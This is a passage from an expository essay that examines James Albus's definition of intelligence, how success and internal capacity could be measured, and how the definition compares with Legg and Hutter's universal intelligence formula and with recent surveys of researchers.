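The range of applications was nevertheless wide. Albus, Quintero and colleagues (1992), in *NIST Support to the Next Generation Controller Program*, listed work on coal mining, nuclear submarines, mail handling and unmanned ground vehicles. Two years later Albus wrote that engineers had designed and implemented RCS systems in these and other areas "to varying degrees". He also reported that programmers could reuse a lot of software, even between quite different applications. He gave no success rates and did not compare these systems with machines built in other ways, so his account is evidence that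 RCS was useful to engineers, but not that it made robots more successful.

A working robot can show that its architecture is good enough for a particular job, at least with that hardware and those programmers and operators, but not that the architecture is necessary. To test whether it is necessary, researchers would have to look for robots that do equally well without it. To learn which elements matter, they could remove one at a time and measure how much performance drops.

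Critics complained that RCS forced engineers to use a certain structure even when another would work better. Albus replied that RCS was a reference model, which describes the functions a system needs and how they relate, and that engineers could implement it in many ways, including with neural networks. This is a fair answer to the charge of rigidity, but it weakens RCS as a scientific theory. If almost any robot design can count as an implementation, a successful robot provides little evidence for RCS in particular.

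The same problem arose with the main rival approach, Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, in which simple behaviors run in parallel and some override others. Its supporters denied that robots needed a central model of the world. In *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, a white paper for a workshop on measuring machine intelligence, Meystel, Albus and colleagues (2000) answered that these robots had a world representation too, "under different label". That may be true, but by that reasoning a robot without an obvious world model could never count as evidence against the theory.

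A robot can show whether people can apply Albus's definition in practice, which requires them to state the goal, recognize success, and estimate how much the robot's actions improve its chances of success. Even a perfect robot would not confirm the definition, because Albus stipulated it.

### Measuring success

In 1991, Albus proposed measuring a planner's effectiveness by the average size and frequency of its surprises, his term for differences between what the system predicted and what happened. An engineer can calculate this from the system's own records, but a planner could score well by attempting only easy, predictable tasks, or by failing every time and correctly predicting each failure.

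In the 2000 white paper, Meystel and colleagues complained that researchers had no way to evaluate their field's progress and that buyers couldn't compare the intelligent systems companies were starting to sell. They adopted Albus's 1991 definition and argued that measuring intelligence could often be reduced to measuring success.

But they also saw why the two differ. Success depends partly on chance and on influences that nobody can measure. It also depends on how engineers divide the work between a machine's body and its controller, since a well-designed body needs less control. If one vehicle crosses a rough field in 95 of 100 attempts and another in 90, the difference could easily be luck. Even if it persisted over thousands of attempts, it might be due to bigger wheels. If the vehicles are similar enough, testers could swap the controllers and see whether the advantage moves with the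 controller.

For this reason, the white paper describes intelligence as a potential ability to solve a task in good time, rather than as success itself. Albus's main definition similarly distinguishes improving the chances of success from achieving it.

The criterion of success can be hard to specify even for an ordinary machine. Meystel and colleagues gave the example of an air conditioning system meant to keep people comfortable. Temperature and humidity are easy to measure, but comfort depends on a combination of them that the designers may not know. The system might have to learn that combination from how often people switch the ventilator on and off. The goal still comes from outside the system, as Albus required, but nobody has written it down, so a tester would first have to find out what the people in the room want.

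One contributor, L. Fogel, proposed measuring intelligence by the diversity of purposes a system can achieve across a range of environments. He added that the value of an achievement depends on who is judging it, so no scale could be absolute, and that the resources used to perform a task should also count. Albus's definition doesn't require diversity, so a tester using it alone could judge a welding robot only on welding and would have no basis for giving extra credit to a robot that can also paint.

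### Measuring what is inside

Albus defines intelligence by behavior, but his account of its degrees mostly concerns the system's internal features (computing power, algorithms and memory). In 1994 he added the efficiency and reliability of the architecture. However, a fast computer with a large memory can behave very badly if its program is wrong.

The two are compatible if the internal factors cause intelligence and the behavior is the result. A tester could then measure both and study how they relate. Processor speed is no more a direct measure of intelligence, though, than engine size is of a car's speed.

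A further difficulty is that a system may not use the knowledge it has stored. The white paper discusses Allen Newell's idea that an ideally intelligent system would use all the knowledge it has that is relevant to its goal. By this standard, a robot with a small memory could be more intelligent than one with a large memory that it searches badly. Albus could accommodate this, since the search method is one of the system's algorithms, but he gave no way to weigh a better algorithm against more knowledge.

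John Horst, a NIST engineer, gave the two kinds of measurement separate names in *A Native Intelligence Metric for Artificial Systems* (2002). Native intelligence is a property of what the system contains, while performance intelligence is its success in achieving goals. In Horst's terms, Albus defined performance intelligence and then explained differences in its level mainly by native intelligence.

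Ricardo Gudwin, a Brazilian computer engineer, argued in *Evaluating Intelligence* (2000) that testers should inspect a system's architecture as well as its behavior. Legg and Hutter replied that only performance matters. Although Albus gave architecture much attention, his definition fits their view because it does not depend on how a system arrives at its actions.

Still, inspection can help predict performance that nobody has observed yet. Suppose two warehouse robots have each made a thousand deliveries without a mistake, one by following a memorized route and the other by mapping its surroundings as it goes. An engineer who looked at their programs would expect only the second to cope when somebody moves a shelf. Legg and Hutter could answer that the testers should have moved a shelf. That is the better test when it is possible, because the mapping program might have a fault that the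 engineer missed. But testers can't try every change in advance, and some failures are too dangerous to risk in a test.

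## Where surveys place the definition: Legg and Hutter, and polls of researchers

Legg and Hutter considered Albus's position unusually close to the definition they proposed in 2007. The main difference is that Albus's definition leaves open how many environments an intelligent system should be able to handle. A warehouse robot that keeps making its deliveries after somebody moves a shelf, for example, can handle at least two.

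### Seventy-one definitions

The 2007 collection contains 71 definitions that Legg and Hutter had gathered over the years. Eighteen come from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter asked readers to email any definitions they had missed, and kept an updated version of the collection online.

Legg and Hutter's collection is not a representative sample, so how often a view appears in it doesn't show how many researchers hold that view. Nine of the psychologists' definitions are second-hand quotations from a single handbook, and one of the 18 from AI researchers is Legg and Hutter's own. Albus comes first among the AI researchers only because the list is roughly alphabetical.

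Still, the three groups use noticeably different words. This table counts the definitions that contain each word or a form of it:

| Word | Collective (18) | Psychologists (35) | AI researchers (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Environment | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Goal | 0 | 2 | 9 |

The count misses synonyms, such as Newell and Simon's "ends", but the pattern is clear enough. Albus's definition mentions an environment and a goal but not learning, which is common in AI researchers' definitions and very unlike dictionary definitions. This is unsurprising because people who build machines have to decide what the machines are for.

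Legg and Hutter picked out three common features in the definitions they surveyed: intelligence is a property of an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into an informal definition, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They left out learning because they thought it was implicit, since an agent must learn in order to succeed in many environments.

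Legg and Hutter also claimed that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, "actually say the same thing but in different words". Wang disagrees, calling the existing working definitions "not equivalent and even incompatible". Definitions can share features and still classify particular cases differently, and Wang is right about at least one pair. An insect that acts purely on instinct is intelligent by Albus's definition but not by Wang's, and rewording the definitions would not remove that disagreement.

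The argument in *Universal Intelligence* has a similar weakness. Legg and Hutter derived their definition from ten psychologists' definitions, which they had grouped together because they saw a similar perspective in them. This shows that some respected psychologists define intelligence much as they do, but not that psychologists in general would accept their definition.

### Albus and the three features

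Albus's definition clearly has the first feature, since his systems sense an environment and act in it. It matches the second even better, because he defined appropriate action by its effect on the probability of success. It lacks the third, because a robot that does one welding job in one factory can meet it without being able to do anything else. He took it as an axiom that every intelligent system has a set of tasks it knows how to do, but he required no minimum number of tasks.

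The word "uncertain" supplies part of what is missing. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent that doesn't fully know its environment may meet situations nobody could have anticipated, so it has to be able to deal with a range of possibilities. A duck landing in a high wind has to deal with a range of gusts, but these are all variations on one problem, and a duck that could handle them all might still be helpless at everything else.

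After quoting Albus's definition, Legg and Hutter wrote that his position is "especially similar to ours". They conceded that the quotation doesn't mention a wide range of environments, but added that later in his paper Albus mentions the need to succeed in a "large variety of circumstances".

The phrase actually comes a few paragraphs before the definition, and Albus didn't repeat it afterwards. Its meaning matters more than the slip about its position. Albus wrote that "in advanced forms" intelligence provides the capacity to act successfully under a large variety of circumstances, so he was describing what highly developed intelligence can do, not a condition every intelligent system must meet.

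Two later passages come close to the same idea. In one, Albus remarked that an intelligent creature can function in a totally unknown environment, "but not well, and not for long". It functions badly because it doesn't know where it is or what is going on, but its senses usually build up an adequate map within a few seconds. In the other, he compared knowledge built into the wiring of a simple brain with explicit knowledge. Built-in knowledge is hard to adapt, because what the creature learns carries over only to very similar situations. Explicit knowledge brings "flexibility and generality", since a creature can apply what it knows about a class of things to all its members. In both passages, Albus treated coping with new situations as something good machinery makes possible, rather than as part of the definition of intelligence.

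Some other definitions in the collection are closer to Legg and Hutter's on this point. The AI researcher David Fogel, for example, called a system intelligent if it generates adaptive behavior "to meet goals in a range of environments".

### Where the two definitions agree

The two definitions are otherwise similar. Neither limits the resources a system may use. Legg and Hutter defend this with the example of a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person. They argue that we wouldn't consider the rat more intelligent than the person just because it did this with a smaller brain.

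Neither definition rules out a system that works by memory alone. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care how a machine works if it can solve a huge range of problems. Albus would have had little reason to object to the table either, since he regarded instinct as a library of ready-made plans.

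The two measures of success are also mathematically related. Legg and Hutter judge an agent by its expected reward. Suppose an environment pays 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

expected reward = 1 × P(success) + 0 × P(failure) = P(success).

In such an environment, the agent with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to succeed. But rewards can also take values between 0 and 1, so Legg and Hutter's measure can distinguish a large benefit from a small one, unlike the probability of success alone.

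### The formula for universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turned their informal definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
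- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, or the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Albus left open how to compare an agent that does well immediately with one that explores first and does better later. Legg and Hutter address this by limiting total reward to 1. Each environment's rewards determine how much early success counts, instead of a single time limit for all tasks. If the reward for a correct action is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and 1/8 in the third, an agent can't explore for long and still score well.

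The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each additional bit of complexity, so simpler environments count more. It comes from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but a test that marked 58 as the right answer would seem perverse.

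Some such weighting is necessary because equal weights for infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter also use the weighting to answer an objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no method beats any other when results are averaged equally over all possible problems. They reply that they don't weight the problems equally. Albus's "large variety of circumstances" has no weighting, so even if he had put the phrase into his definition, a tester couldn't have used it to compare two systems that are good at different things.

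### A specialist and a generalist

An invented example with only three environments shows how the formula works. Success earns a total reward of 1. A specialist always succeeds in the most complex environment and always fails in the other two, while a generalist succeeds half the time in each.

| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
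| 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 bits | 1/1024 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weighted total | | about 0.001 | about 0.14 |

The generalist's total is more than 140 times the specialist's. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation and repeats that action 90% of the time. The simple program would learn something useful in many environments, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess.

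Albus's definition reverses this ranking if the standard is the specialist's own goal, because the specialist always succeeds in the 10-bit environment and the generalist succeeds only half the time. Both rankings are valid. The specialist is the better choice for someone who wants a strong chess opponent, and the generalist is better for someone who doesn't yet know what the job will be.

Albus's definition can also produce the other ranking if the people who set the goal make it broad enough. Suppose they draw one of the three environments at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and the goal is to succeed in whichever one comes up. The 10-bit environment comes up once in 289 draws on average, so the specialist succeeds about 0.35% of the time and the generalist 50%. Universal intelligence is then much like Albus's standard where the goal is always reward and the uncertainty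 is about which computable environment the agent is in.

That is the best argument for calling the two positions especially similar, but Albus let people choose a machine's goal, and this difference is important. A factory can have good reasons to want a machine that does only one thing. Legg and Hutter would give that machine a low score however well it worked.

Their measure doesn't always favor breadth, though. In the example, an agent that succeeded only in the 2-bit environment would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. The full formula covers infinitely many environments, but the simple ones still have the most weight. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score well compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specializes in processing information from human senses. Albus's scale, by contrast, runs from an insect to an Einstein.

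### Two difficulties with the measure

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score except in special cases. Legg and Hutter accept this, and argue that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. They compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. A random sequence has no significant pattern, but mathematicians can check only for some patterns. If they redefined "random" to mean passing a fixed list of tests, somebody could use an obvious rule to construct a sequence that passed them all.

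Testers could estimate the score by trying an agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo used such a measure in his C-Test, which asks people to continue sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m). The C-Test shows that the substitution can work, but it doesn't measure how well people act in an environment that responds to them, which is what Albus, Legg and Hutter all wanted to assess.

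The second difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by no more than a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run a program that simulates the other. But a few bits can change which agent scores higher. Suppose that on another machine, the 10-bit environment in the example takes 2 bits to describe and the 2-bit environment takes 10. The specialist now scores 0.25, while the generalist still scores about 0.14.

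Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, but they knew of no elegant way to choose one. Albus's definition requires people to decide which goals count. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't, but choosing a machine still involves some of the same judgment because it helps determine which environments matter most.

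### Polls of researchers

Monett and Lewis (2018), in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, presented preliminary results from a survey of professionals in several sectors. They hoped the survey would help create a "unified message" about the goal and definition of AI. None of the eight works their chapter cites is by Albus, though the complete list of definitions appeared on a separate website.

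Agreement with a definition can be hard to interpret, because someone can agree that intelligence means adapting to an environment without having considered whether that excludes insects that act purely on instinct. To find out whether people reject Albus's view, a survey would have to include questions about such cases.

It is also hard to know whom Monett and Lewis's respondents represent. Lewis asked recipients of the invitation, *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, to forward it to "any homo sapiens" who might be interested. Forwarding is a good way to reach people in different professions, but it attracts those who already care about definitions and makes it impossible to calculate a response rate.

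More recently, a team at the IT University of Copenhagen surveyed researchers about criteria for intelligence. The team was concerned that researchers rarely specify in papers what they mean by "intelligence", and so often talk past each other. Heinrich (2024), in *Survey*, invited members of a neuroscience mailing list to take part. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) reports the results, based on 303 complete responses from fields including natural language processing, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. The three criteria with the most agreement were generalization, adaptability and reasoning.

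Albus's definition doesn't mention reasoning, generalization or adaptive behavior. Elsewhere in his theory, he associated reasoning with higher levels of intelligence, and generalization and adaptive behavior with explicit knowledge. The survey therefore fits his description of advanced intelligence much better than his minimum requirements. This may be because respondents to a survey about language models probably compare the models with human beings, while Albus also had bees and thermostats in mind.

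A list of abilities does not necessarily conflict with a definition based on success, either. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of abilities such as reasoning and learning, and allow that other abilities, including some that people lack, might produce it too. On that view, the respondents named the usual causes of intelligence. But many respondents would probably not call a system intelligent if it succeeded at its goal without generalizing, adapting or reasoning, while Albus would have no reason to refuse.

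Most respondents evidently also held actual machines to a stricter standard than Albus did. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* found that only 29% considered then-current NLP systems intelligent, even though those systems could do far more than a thermostat, which Albus included on his scale. The respondents were judging the systems of about two years ago, so the figure is a poor guide to what researchers think of today's.

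This counts against Albus's definition as a description of how researchers use the word, but he never meant it as one. A poll could provide evidence about its value as a working definition by asking people who build intelligent systems whether it helps them. Only 16.2% of the respondents, or about 49 people, saw developing such systems as a research goal, so even a large majority of the whole sample might not reflect the opinion of that group.
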